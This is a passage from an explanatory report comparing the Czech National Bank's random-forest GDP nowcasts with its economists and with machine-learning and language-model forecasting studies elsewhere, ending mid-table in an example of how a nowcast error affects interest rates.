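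It is harder to say how much work this would save, because the team also estimates wages, prices and the components of GDP, and somebody has to maintain the forest. So far there is no obvious effect on the bank's staff numbers. Michl (2026) reports in *Governor's Lecture at MIT* that the CNB cut its positions from 1,516 to 1,439 in 2023 and has kept them there since. He presents the cuts as part of the bank's cost savings during the period of high inflation.

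### Will the machine soon be better?

Michl's optimism comes partly from the bank's experience with inflation. At MIT, he said the previous generation of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models had failed. These models derive forecasts from assumptions about how households and firms behave. When he became governor in 2022, the bank's model implied raising interest rates from 7% to 8%, 10% or more. The board kept them at 7%, and inflation was back at the 2% target by February 2024.

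He also cited his paper on random forests for inflation, in which the bank's method beat standard versions of the model and traditional linear models. Both examples concern inflation, and the DSGE model is used to forecast several years rather than to estimate current GDP. They are good reasons to try machine learning, but they offer little evidence about whether a random forest will overtake the economists at nowcasting.

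There are some reasons to expect progress. The forest gains four quarters of data a year, though that adds only about 3% to the 120 or so quarters the bank already has. The bank can also add indicators or improve the algorithm, and AI already helps the staff write the code and retrain the models, so they can test more ideas. But a better algorithm can't remove the error that comes from revisions to GDP and from spending that no early indicator captures.

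The economists will benefit from a better forest too. If its average error fell to 0.15, they could adopt its estimate and change it only when they had information the forest lacked. The forest would stay clearly ahead only if their changes made the estimate worse on average, so the prediction depends on the economists' judgement as well as on the technology. This could happen, since people can be overconfident or count the same news twice.

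In January 2024 the CNB chose three independent teams to examine its monetary policy framework, and it published the results in 2025. Michl summarised their main conclusion as advice to use a variety of models instead of relying on one main model. Replacing the economists' combined estimate with a single forest would go against that advice.

Averaging the two estimates might be more accurate than choosing one of them. If their errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.6, the average error of the combination would be about 0.19 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.21 points, and the bank would gain almost nothing. The CNB could calculate the actual correlation from its existing records.

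Even if Michl is right, confirming it may take a long time. The table uses the same approximation as before, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

| True advantage of the machine (percentage points) | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 2 |

Only a very large improvement in the model would show up quickly. To lead by 0.10 points, the model would have to cut its average error from 0.22 to 0.11 while the economists' error stayed at 0.21. If it gained a steady lead of 0.05 points at the start of 2027, the bank would probably need until about 2034 to be reasonably sure the lead was real.

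## Machine-learning GDP estimates in other countries

Researchers elsewhere have tested machine-learning nowcasts on many more quarters than the 15 or fewer in the Czech comparison, though almost always in backtests. Most compared machine learning with older statistical models, such as bridge equations and dynamic factor models. Only a few compared it with professional economists, as Michl did. A method can be more accurate than the older models but less accurate than economists, who can use those models and their own judgement.

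### The newest comparisons

The broadest recent test is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025). It compared seven traditional models with 11 machine-learning methods in six countries over 25 quarters, from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, re-estimating every model each time a new GDP figure came out. The RMSEs below are in percentage points of GDP growth, rounded to whole points in the paper. The results do not specify whether growth is quarter-on-quarter or year-on-year.

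| Country | Indicators | Quarters of data | Most accurate method | Its RMSE | Random forest's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | 76 | Dynamic factor model | 1 | 3 |
| France | 77 | 96 | Bridge equation | 2 | 4 |
| India | 15 | 92 | Dynamic factor model | 2 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 13 | 40 | LASSO or elastic net | 6 | 9 |
| Türkiye | 55 | 76 | Elastic net | 1 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 51 | Bridge equation | 1 | 2 |

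The random forest did not come first in any country, and where a machine-learning method did, it was a linear one. The leading methods often had similar errors (in France the elastic net's error also rounds to 2 points), but the forest's error was usually noticeably larger.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn blame the shortness of GDP series, which makes flexible methods prone to overfitting. They tested this on simulated economies in which they knew exactly how GDP depended on the indicators. In a purely linear economy with 120 quarters of data, about as many as the Czech Republic has, the elastic net's RMSE was 56% lower than that of a simple model based on past growth, while the random forest's was only 17% lower. When they added curved relationships and interactions between indicators, which should suit a random forest, the forest's advantage over the simple model shrank to 6% and the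 elastic net's to 5%. A traditional method that extracts only those common movements in the indicators that are related to GDP did best, with an RMSE 12% lower than the simple model's.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The machine-learning methods used all the indicators, while the researchers chose the traditional models' indicators partly by adding and dropping series to get the lowest RMSE. If they used the test quarters for this search, the traditional models had the benefit of hindsight. The machine-learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the paper reports their results for whichever of two ways of converting monthly data to quarterly worked better.

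A study from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, a regional lender, reached the opposite conclusion. In *GDP Nowcasting*, Tsukarev, Poghosyan and colleagues (2025) tested three traditional models and nine machine-learning methods on Armenia, using 22 monthly indicators, and Belarus, using 20. The test covered 26 quarters, from the third quarter of 2018 to the end of 2024. They seasonally adjusted most of the series and took differences, so the errors, in percentage points, are probably for quarter-on-quarter growth.

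| Method | Armenia, RMSE | Armenia, average error | Belarus, RMSE | Belarus, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 3.56 | 2.20 | 2.34 | 2.02 |
| Mixed-data sampling | 3.38 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Dynamic factor model | 3.63 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.68 |
| LASSO | 3.38 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 1.51 |
| Random forest | 3.41 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| Support vector machine | 3.45 | 2.53 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

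In Belarus, the support vector machine was clearly more accurate than the bridge equation, and the forest was not far behind. In Armenia, the LASSO and mixed-data sampling tied for the lowest RMSE, while the forest had the lowest average error, but none of the differences from the bridge equation was statistically significant. For GDP growth, the paper's general conclusion that machine learning gives more accurate nowcasts therefore rests mainly on the results for Belarus.

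Tsukarev and colleagues also combined the methods, using a regression to set the weights, and cut the RMSE for Armenia to 2.55. That is about 25% lower than the RMSE of the best single method, which is suspiciously good. With up to 12 sets of estimates and only 26 quarters, the regression probably had to set the weights using the same quarters it was tested on. Kant and colleagues set such weights using only past quarters in their Dutch study, and the resulting nowcasts were less accurate than a simple average.

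The newest study, *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* (Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca, 2026), uses about 359 series, including Google searches and satellite measurements of night-time light from 198 hotels, 7 airports and other sites. The researchers fed different selections of these series into 11 methods, which produced 1,858 estimates for each quarter at each stage of the data. The test covered nine quarters, from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024. A dynamic factor model and a neural network (a method that passes data through layers of weighted sums) were the most accurate and consistent, followed by a Bayesian regression model and the random forest.

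Saboin and colleagues report an average RMSE of 0.72 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for a "human" benchmark. Both figures are for annualised quarterly growth, so 0.72 corresponds to about 0.18 points of growth before annualising. The benchmark is a set of 17 indicators that the researchers picked by hand and ran through the same kinds of model, not a set of estimates made by people. The researchers discarded every specification with an above-median error in the test quarters before calculating the 0.72, whereas the 1.01 includes the methods that did badly. With the 17 hand-picked indicators, the random forest had an RMSE of 0.73 and the best method 0.54. Expert choice of indicators seems to have worked about as well as the much larger search.

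The largest reported gains are for Singapore. *Opening the Black Box*, a doctoral thesis (Attolico, 2025), used about 70 variables to nowcast the country's GDP growth from the start of 2017 to mid-2023. Penalised linear regressions, neural networks and methods that condense the variables typically had errors 40% to 60% lower than the benchmarks, which included a dynamic factor model. Attolico did not list the random forest among the methods with gains of that size.

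### The Dutch results in detail

The best evidence for random forests comes from the Netherlands, where Kant and colleagues tested them on 108 quarters, from 1992 to 2018. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for quarter-on-quarter growth, calculated from the ratios in their paper. Always guessing the average of past growth would have given an RMSE of 0.67.

| Date of the estimate | Random forest | Dynamic factor model | LASSO |
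|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Second month | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Third month | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One month after the quarter | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two months after | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The forest was ahead of the dynamic factor model by at most 0.05 points and behind it by at most 0.06. Its lead in the first two months was statistically significant, though Kant and colleagues advise caution about the test. The forest was also the most accurate method for forecasts one and two quarters ahead, but it improved on the average of past growth by only 3% to 8%.

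Four more months of data reduced the forest's error by 0.02 points, compared with 0.13 for the factor model. One likely reason is that the forest weights many indicators evenly, so a highly informative late release, such as industrial output, changes its estimate too little.

The IMF paper's results contradict the Dutch ones less than they seem to. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn assumed that every indicator for the quarter had already been published. In practice, that happens only some weeks after the quarter ends, when the factor model was also the most accurate in the Netherlands. A random forest that does poorly in their test might still have been the best choice in the middle of the quarter.

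### Machine learning against economists

New Zealand's central bank has gone further than most in comparing machine learning with what it already used. *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, 2018) tested each method on about 550 indicators exactly as they stood three or four weeks before the GDP release. This was possible because the bank had an unusually good record, having saved its database every quarter since 2009. The test covered 37 quarters, up to the start of 2018. The errors are in percentage points of growth on the previous quarter.

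| Method | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| LASSO | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| The bank's suite of statistical models | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Factor model | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Past GDP growth only | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Of the methods in this test, boosted trees are the most similar to a random forest. Each new boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, whereas a random forest builds its trees independently. Boosted trees were about as accurate as the bank's existing models. The three best methods had average errors about 0.04 points lower than those of the existing models.

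These results also suggest how hard it is to tell such methods apart. After 37 quarters, a gap in average error of 0.10 points between the support vector machine and the model based on past growth was just significant, but the boosted trees' gap of 0.05 points was not. Michl's gap is 0.01 points, and it comes from fewer than half as many quarters.

The table does not include the bank's economists' forecasts because the bank's suite consists only of models. Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi's *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning algorithms*, a follow-up with about 600 indicators, added the bank's official forecasts to the comparison. It concluded that machine learning could "significantly improve" on standard models, but only that it had "the potential to improve" the official forecasts.

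Machine learning has not displaced older methods in New Zealand. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand publishes a nowcast called Kiwi-GDP, which it produces with a dynamic factor model. Bayarmagnai's *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP using a dynamic factor model* describes the model as an addition to the bank's existing tools. For the official figure, the staff look at all their models and then apply judgement. A factor model handles missing data and mixed frequencies well, so the bank may have had reasons other than accuracy for choosing it.

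According to Kant and colleagues, the economist Yoon found in 2022 that boosted trees and random forests estimated Japan's GDP more accurately than the Bank of Japan and the IMF did. Attolico reports that the Singapore models also did better than official projections by major financial institutions. Both results resemble Gawthorpe's for the Czech Republic. But the models may have had newer data than the forecasters. The IMF, for example, publishes its main forecasts only twice a year, with updates in between. The CNB avoided this problem by giving both sides the same deadline.

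Some studies that appear to compare models with economists compare them with other models. A study that Kant and colleagues cite found that only one version of the LASSO estimated American GDP better than the nowcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which comes from a dynamic factor model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a live test of language models, also counts the New York bank's nowcast as an economists' estimate, along with the Atlanta bank's, which comes from bridge equations. The same test has a better human benchmark, the median estimate of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, a news and data company, in the week before each release.

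### What decides which method wins

Much of the Dutch forest's success came in ordinary times. The table below compares it with the dynamic factor model in different states of the economy. A value of 1 means that the model's RMSE was no lower than that of a forecast using the average of past growth.

| State of the economy | Quarters | Forest, second month | Factor model, second month | Forest, two months after | Factor model, two months after |
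|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 22 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Moderate growth | 29 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Expansion | 57 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

In recessions, the late data improved the factor model's estimates far more than the forest's. One reason may be that a forest can't estimate a fall deeper than any in its training data. In moderate growth, the forest beat the benchmark and the factor model did not. In expansions, which made up more than half of the test, guessing average growth was about as accurate as using either model with its 83 indicators.

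The same pattern appears in Türkiye. Over the whole IMF test, which included the pandemic, the random forest did much worse than the elastic net. When Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn repeated the test on the stable years from 2012 to 2017, the forest came second, behind the bridge equation. The calm since 2023 has probably helped the Czech random forest too.

By contrast, *Predictive economics* (2025), a review of machine learning in the field, cites research in which trees and neural networks improved most on classical models at long horizons and near turning points. The Dutch forest's results fit this pattern for long horizons. Two quarters before a recession quarter, the forest was the most accurate method, with an error 8% to 9% below the benchmark's. One quarter before, the LASSO was slightly more accurate in two of the three months.

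Extreme shocks are a separate problem. From 2020 to 2022, none of the methods in the IMF paper beat a simple model based on past growth in India, Mauritius or Vietnam. However, the simple model's figures are odd, because its RMSE in Mauritius was 1 point in the pandemic years and 8 points over the whole test, although the pandemic should have been the hardest period to estimate.

An economy can also change gradually. In *Adaptive Trees*, Woloszko (2020) tried to deal with this by giving recent quarters more weight when the economy seemed to be changing. The method forecast growth 3 to 12 months ahead in six large economies about as accurately as the OECD's existing model, and generally more accurately than an ordinary random forest.

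The number of indicators seems to matter less than expected, given that machine learning should benefit from having many series to choose from. It did well with 550 indicators in New Zealand, but the factor model did best in China with 90, and penalised regressions did best in Mauritius with 13. The length of the GDP series more plausibly limits forests. But in the artificial linear economies, going from 40 to 200 quarters raised the forest's advantage over past growth only from 8% to 22%, while the elastic net's rose from 24% to 63%.

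The most accurate method changes with the stage of the quarter and the state of the economy, so a bank that has to choose one in advance can easily choose badly. Taking an equally weighted average of the methods is safer. In the Netherlands, the average's RMSE was at most 0.04 points above that of the best method at every stage from the first month of the quarter onwards.

### Are favourable results more likely to be published?

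Studies in which machine learning fails to beat older methods are probably published less often, although none of the studies here measured this. A researcher who finds that a random forest is no better than a bridge equation has less to write about, and a journal may be less interested. Such tests can stay unpublished for years without anyone intending to mislead.

The number of methods tested has a similar effect within a single paper. Tsukarev and colleagues tested nine machine-learning methods and three traditional ones. If all 12 had been equally good, machine learning would still have come first three times out of four by chance. In the IMF paper, 11 of the 18 methods were machine learning, so on the same assumption it would have won about 61% of the time. It won in two of the six countries, which makes the traditional models' result more striking, even allowing for their hand-picked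 indicators.

A new method can also look better than it is if it is compared only with weak models. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn point out that most studies use a simple benchmark, such as a model of past growth, or only a few other models. Beating such a benchmark is a reasonable first test, but central banks already have better models. In New Zealand, the support vector machine's average error was 23% lower than that of the model based on past growth, but only 12% lower than that of the models the bank was already using.

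Some incentives favor older methods too. Now that machine learning is popular, a paper showing that older methods still perform better is also news, and the IMF paper is an example. Central banks that rely on factor models may also be slow to publish evidence against those models.

Announcements by central banks go through a similar selection. Michl would be unlikely to have lectured on the CNB's random forest in Kyoto if its errors had been twice as large as the economists'. Other banks may have run similar live tests since 2023 and not published disappointing results. A bank can avoid this problem by announcing the model, the deadline and the error measure before the first quarter of the test, and then publishing every result.

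## Language models as economic forecasters

Unlike a random forest, which works only with numbers, a language model can answer a question in words, so an economist can ask it for current GDP growth. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on the question, the answer so far and the patterns in its training text. The choice is partly random, so the same question might produce 0.4% one time and 0.5% the next. Researchers often ask many times and look at the range of answers. If the model can search the web, it can also use this week's data.

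An economist can also use a language model to turn text into numbers for another model. For example, the language model could score newspaper articles about the economy from −1 (gloomy) to +1 (cheerful), and the monthly average would become one more column in the random forest's table. Third, the economist can have the language model write and run statistical code, in which case an ordinary statistical model produces the GDP estimate.

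### The Czech trial of o1 and Grok 2

In early 2025 the CNB published its first trial of language models, which concerned inflation rather than GDP. The prompt began "Assume you are at time τ with no access to any later information", where τ was a quarter between the start of 2019 and the third quarter of 2024. It then asked for the model's best independent forecast of year-on-year Czech consumer price inflation for the next year. The prompt contained no economic data.

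The Czech National Bank compared the answers with forecasts from financial market analysts and from its own core model. The table shows root-mean-square errors (RMSEs) in percentage points for inflation one year ahead.

| Forecaster | Stable inflation (5 quarters) | High inflation (8 quarters) | Return to target (6 quarters) | All 19 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 1.09 | 7.94 | 1.81 | 5.28 |
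| CNB core model | 0.79 | 8.41 | 0.50 | 5.48 |
| Grok 2 | 0.50 | 9.05 | 3.45 | 6.19 |
| Financial market analysts | 0.96 | 9.99 | 2.31 | 6.63 |

The o1 model came first overall, but only because its forecasts were slightly less wrong during the eight quarters of surging inflation. RMSE squares each error, so those quarters account for about 95% of o1's total squared error and 99% of the core model's. In the other 11 quarters, the implied RMSE is about 1.5 points for o1 and 0.65 for the core model.

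The surge is also the period when hindsight would have helped most. For most of 2021, o1's forecasts pointed to a persistent rise in inflation, while the analysts expected a quick return to the target. The analysts made their forecasts at the time, whereas o1 and Grok 2 came out in 2024, when the internet was full of articles about the surge. The o1 model can't simply have reproduced the published inflation figures, because its forecasts still missed by about 8 points. But learning from its training text that inflation generally rose sharply after the pandemic would have been enough to push its forecasts in the right direction.

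The bank described the trial as a first test and drew no definitive conclusions. It warned that the models are black boxes, so nobody knows what interest rates or exchange rates their forecasts assume. It also warned that they can produce made-up information in backtests, that they are less reliable outside their training data, and that randomness in their output makes results hard to reproduce. It recommended the models as a support tool for analysts.

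A second part of the trial used embeddings to prepare data for inflation nowcasts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In an invented example with two numbers per text, butter is (0.8, 0.3), "oils and fats" is (0.9, 0.2) and "mobile phones" is (0.1, 0.8). The distance from butter to oils and fats is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and the distance to mobile phones is √(0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.86, so the program files butter under oils and fats. The bank's embeddings had 3,072 numbers each.

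The bank used this method to sort thousands of products from Tesco's Czech online shop into the categories of the consumer price index. The result agreed with a sorting based on Tesco's own categories for 99.7% of products at the broadest level, 89.2% at the level of categories such as "oils and fats" and 80.1% at the most detailed level. These percentages don't directly measure accuracy, since an online shop may list baby food under "For children" rather than under food. The trial covered only the sorting, so it can't show how much the extra prices would improve an inflation nowcast.

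Both chatbots are now old. The bank used a random forest, which Blaha and colleagues describe, for its later work on inflation. Researchers elsewhere have tested newer language models.

### Remembered answers in backtests

Unlike a random forest trained on data up to 2019, a language model trained on text up to 2024 has information about 2020 from countless articles about the pandemic. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't remove it. Economists call the resulting distortion lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a good forecast in a backtest may come from reasoning or from recall, and the result alone doesn't show which.

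In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at Russia's central bank, developed a simple way to check for this. In one example, they told the language model Kimi-K2 that it was 15 May 2005 and that it must not use knowledge of events after May 2002, apart from three figures in the prompt: the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), US GDP growth (3.6% on the year) and inflation (3.5%). The model forecast an interest rate of 5.0% a year later and justified it by the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s. The Fed's actual rate on that date was 5%. The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the number came from the 1990s or from the model's training text about 2006.

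The test repeats the question with the same three figures but changes the date to February 2030. If the model used only the figures and its knowledge from before May 2002, both versions should produce the same range of forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 dates from 2005 to early 2025, collecting 100 answers to each version. The models forecast interest rates, inflation and GDP growth one year ahead, and none of them passed the test.

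A model might also fail because it reacts to the date itself, for example by associating 2030 with science fiction. Eliseev and Seleznev partly checked this by moving the cut-off close to the models' release and trying dates up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts then varied much less than they had between the real and fake dates. The three models came out in 2025 and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models may follow the instruction better. A researcher would have to test that before trusting a backtest.

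A backtest may overstate a model's accuracy in real use even if the model can't recall the outcome. For a past quarter, its training text includes details of government measures, speeches and medical reports that the researcher didn't put in the prompt. Most of that background is missing for the current quarter unless the model can find it online.

It can be particularly hard to spot when a language model is recalling a GDP figure rather than forecasting it. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a 2025 study by Crane and colleagues in which language models reproduced US GDP growth as a mixture of first releases and later revisions. A recalled figure may therefore differ from the first official release by a few tenths of a percentage point and look like a genuine forecasting error.

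The distortion is easier to measure in finance, which has many more predictions to check. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the test year with models whose training text extends beyond it. Both kinds scored news headlines for a trading strategy. The table shows the strategy's average return in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | Without later text | With later text | Increase |
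|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 10% |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 17% |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 | 9.7 | 64% |

Better training data in later years probably can't explain the increase, because the PIT models, which were trained without later text, performed about equally well from 2014 onwards. The percentages don't apply to GDP. A model may recall a country's GDP growth more easily than a small firm's share price, because millions of web pages repeat the GDP figure. But a quarterly series is too short to measure the effect as precisely.

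### Remedies

Training a separate model for each year, as in *DatedGPT*, prevents the problem but is expensive. Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, so a backtest would be fair but would test a model that nobody would choose to use.

An easier method is to hide names and dates from the model. This may work for a company, but a country's GDP is hard to disguise. If the prompt mentions a fall of more than 8% in one quarter, the model can match it to spring 2020 even without a date.

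Researchers can also measure recall directly by asking the model for the outcome without giving it any information from the time, while allowing it to answer "unknown". If it still gives the right figure, the figure must come from training, and the researchers can check whether the model forecasts better in the cases it recalls. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) applies a similar idea to currencies by building a portfolio only from what the model remembers about past returns. The paper also compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, whose training data run to a later date. If GPT-4o is better only in the months that GPT-3.5's training data don't cover, memory is a likely reason.

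The safest remedy is to test the model only on figures published after its training ended. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using such models in economics, argues that economists can manage leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. But quarterly GDP provides only about 12 new results in three years. The CNB's random forest can run largely unchanged for that long, whereas most chatbots are obsolete long before then. Researchers could get results sooner by testing one model on 30 countries at once, although a global shock would affect many of the countries' forecast errors in the same quarter.

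### Live estimates of American GDP

The most relevant live test took place in the United States. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 on 16 economic indicators, with releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The models could search the web and made a new estimate every hour until the official figure came out. As a check, the researchers had the models keep estimating for five days after each release, and the estimates jumped to the official figure.

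The researchers judged the GDP estimates by simulating bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if growth turns out to be between 2.0% and 2.5%. Every hour, the researchers bet an imaginary $1 on the range that contained the model's latest estimate. If contracts for that range cost 25 cents each, $1 bought four, so a correct bet made a $3 profit and a wrong one lost $1.

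All four models made a profit on GDP. Three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and only the New York Fed's did better. This evidence is limited because hundreds of bets could win or lose together. In one period alone, GPT-5's estimates led to 1,423 bets, all on the same GDP figure. The returns also depend on market prices and can't be converted into an average error to compare with the CNB's 0.22 points.

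For all 16 indicators together, the researchers used a score that gives more weight to releases that usually move the stock market:

score = (C − M) / (C + M)

The score compares two sets of predictions of the market's reaction to each release, one based on the model's estimate and the other on the median estimate of the economists whom Bloomberg surveys. A positive score means that the model's predictions had a smaller sum of squared errors. GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is effectively a tie because its sum was only about 0.8% smaller than the economists'. The other three models scored lower.

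The models did well on production and housing but worse than the economists on inflation and consumer spending. They had a timing advantage, because the score uses each model's last estimate before the release, while the economists submitted theirs during the final week. The researchers looked for signs that the models had copied the economists' estimates or the Fed's nowcasts from the web and found none.

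In July and August 2026, the researchers tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5, first by adding a financial-analysis tool and then by using a team of agents, with one agent doing the research and another checking it.

| Set-up | Score | M compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −0.080 | 17% larger |
| With financial tool | −0.055 | 12% larger |
| Team of agents | +0.020 | 4% smaller |

The team's estimates stayed closer to the economists' consensus. When the single agent departed from the consensus, it was usually by too much, and only 38% of its departures were in the right direction, compared with 54% for the team. If the official figure differs from the consensus by s, and a model departs from the consensus by a and gets the direction right with probability p, the expected squared miss changes by

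a² − 2as(2p − 1)

With p = 0.38, the second part also adds to the error, so any departure makes the estimate worse. With p = 0.54, a departure helps only if it is smaller than 0.16s. Measured in units of each indicator's usual surprise, the official figures differed from the consensus by 0.62 on average, so the limit is about 0.10. The team's average departure was 0.26. The team must therefore have got its positive score by being right when the surprise or the market's reaction was large, and in a two-month test that could easily be luck.

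Some economists train similar models on numbers instead of text. In his 2024 speech *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, Hyun Song Shin, then head of research at the BIS, explained that a model can learn to guess the next figure in a series the same way it learns to guess the next word. He expected such models to help with nowcasting, but warned central banks against "magical thinking", because even a good model needs plentiful and timely data.

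The BIS has since built such a model, which *BISTRO* introduces and demonstrates on inflation. Economists can load their own series and see, for example, how the inflation forecast changes if they assume higher oil prices. *Introducing BISTRO* reports that the model performs well compared with traditional methods. This is encouraging for GDP forecasting, but inflation is published monthly and GDP quarterly, so a model has three times as many inflation figures to learn from.

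### Contests between bots and professional forecasters

Language models have improved quickly at general forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores. Negative scores mean the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Statistically significant? |
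|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but as with the CNB's 0.01-point gap, this doesn't prove that the two sides forecast equally well. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals' true advantage could be anywhere from about −6 to +6.5 points. The four best individual forecasters were all human. In July 2026, results from ForecastBench, another contest, suggested that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

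These contests are good evidence that language models can weigh news, but they don't show how accurately the models can estimate Czech GDP. A typical question in the spring contest was whether OpenAI would file to go public before a certain date. A bot answers such a question with a probability and can do well by finding the right articles. A GDP nowcast has to come within about 0.2 points of the official figure, and most of the useful information is in dozens of numerical series that need seasonal adjustment. The human opponents also differ, because Metaculus's professionals answer questions on many subjects, while the CNB's economists specialise in the Czech economy and have eight GDP models.

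The CNB could test this itself at little cost. On each forecasting day, it could give a current language model the same data as the forest and the economists, ask for an estimate 100 times and record the median. It would also have to record the model version, because a series that mixed versions would not measure the accuracy of any one of them.

### AI-written code and how to check it

For GDP, the CNB uses AI mainly to help write machine-learning code and retrain the models. The bank was already testing Anthropic's Claude for programming in early 2025. Using AI this way carries less risk that a language model will reproduce GDP figures from its training data, because the estimate comes from the data and the statistical model. But a coding mistake can also give the backtest information that was not available at the time. If a program includes June's industrial output in an estimate dated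 30 June, before the statistical office had published that figure, the backtest will look more accurate than it should.

The BIS published a framework for such work the day before the Kyoto lecture. Perez-Cruz (2026), in *MaRCo@BIS*, describes plain-text files that guide an ordinary AI coding agent through an econometric analysis. The agent also gets a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a library of tested code, so it can look up the equations of a dynamic factor model, for example, instead of reconstructing them from its training. This reduces the risk of a wrong formula, but an economist still has to check that the data are suitable and that the model fits the question.

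A harder problem is that agents can quickly try many versions of a model. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) that this worsens the problem of researchers' hidden choices. Suppose an agent tests 200 equally good versions of the forest on 13 quarters, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Luck alone would make the best version look about 0.06 points more accurate than it is, which is more than a quarter of the forest's average error. Shin proposes a procedure that lets others audit the agent's search. A bank could also hold back the latest quarters until the agent has settled on one version.

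Language models can both write and check code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 of them, or 78%. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial or the model's own mistakes, so 78% is not an error rate for economics. But it suggests that code written by people also needs much more checking than it usually gets. In 496 cases, the workflow found a way to run a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy.

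Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, built a website of economic analysis in his spare time with Claude and had OpenAI's Codex cross-check some of the work. In *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), he says AI analysis is "completely reliable" if fact-checking agents review it, though still less creative than the best human work. This is one expert's experience rather than a measured error rate, and two agents can miss the same mistake, especially if they start from the same faulty data.

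Economists can also test the code on artificial data with known answers, or rerun it with the data as they stood on an earlier date. Live forecasts provide another check. If the code accidentally uses future figures in the backtest, the model's errors will be much larger in live use, when those figures don't exist yet.

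## How the estimate enters interest-rate decisions

The nowcast enters interest-rate decisions through g3+, the CNB's core DSGE model. The bank's economists enter their estimates of current growth, wages and prices as the starting point, add an outlook for the country's trading partners, and use the model to forecast the following years. The forecast includes a path for interest rates that brings inflation back to about 2%.

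The seven members of the Bank Board, including the governor, then vote, and a simple majority decides. They can choose a different rate from the one in the forecast, and they also vote on rates between forecasts. In June 2026, before the summer forecast was ready, they raised the main rate by 0.25 percentage points to 3.75%, the first increase in four years, as TVP World's *Czech bank chief euro adoption now could fuel inflation* reported. Growth is only one of the things the Board considers. GDP had grown by only 0.2% on the previous quarter at the start of the year, but wages were rising fast and services inflation was persistent.

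### How far a miss of 0.2 points carries

Suppose the nowcast of growth on the previous quarter is 0.2 percentage points too high, so the forecast starts with output 0.2% above its true level. A simplified example can show what happens next. It rests on four assumptions, none of which comes from g3+:

- The economists know how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation, so they treat all the extra output as excess demand.
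- The error in output shrinks by a fifth each quarter.
- Output that is 1% too high adds 0.05 percentage points to the rise in prices each quarter.
- The implied interest rate follows a version of the rule that the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

error in the rate = 0.5 × error in current output + 1.5 × error in forecast inflation

| Quarter | Output too high by (%) | Added to the quarter's price rise (points) | Price level too high by (%) |
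|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One quarter later | 0.160 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
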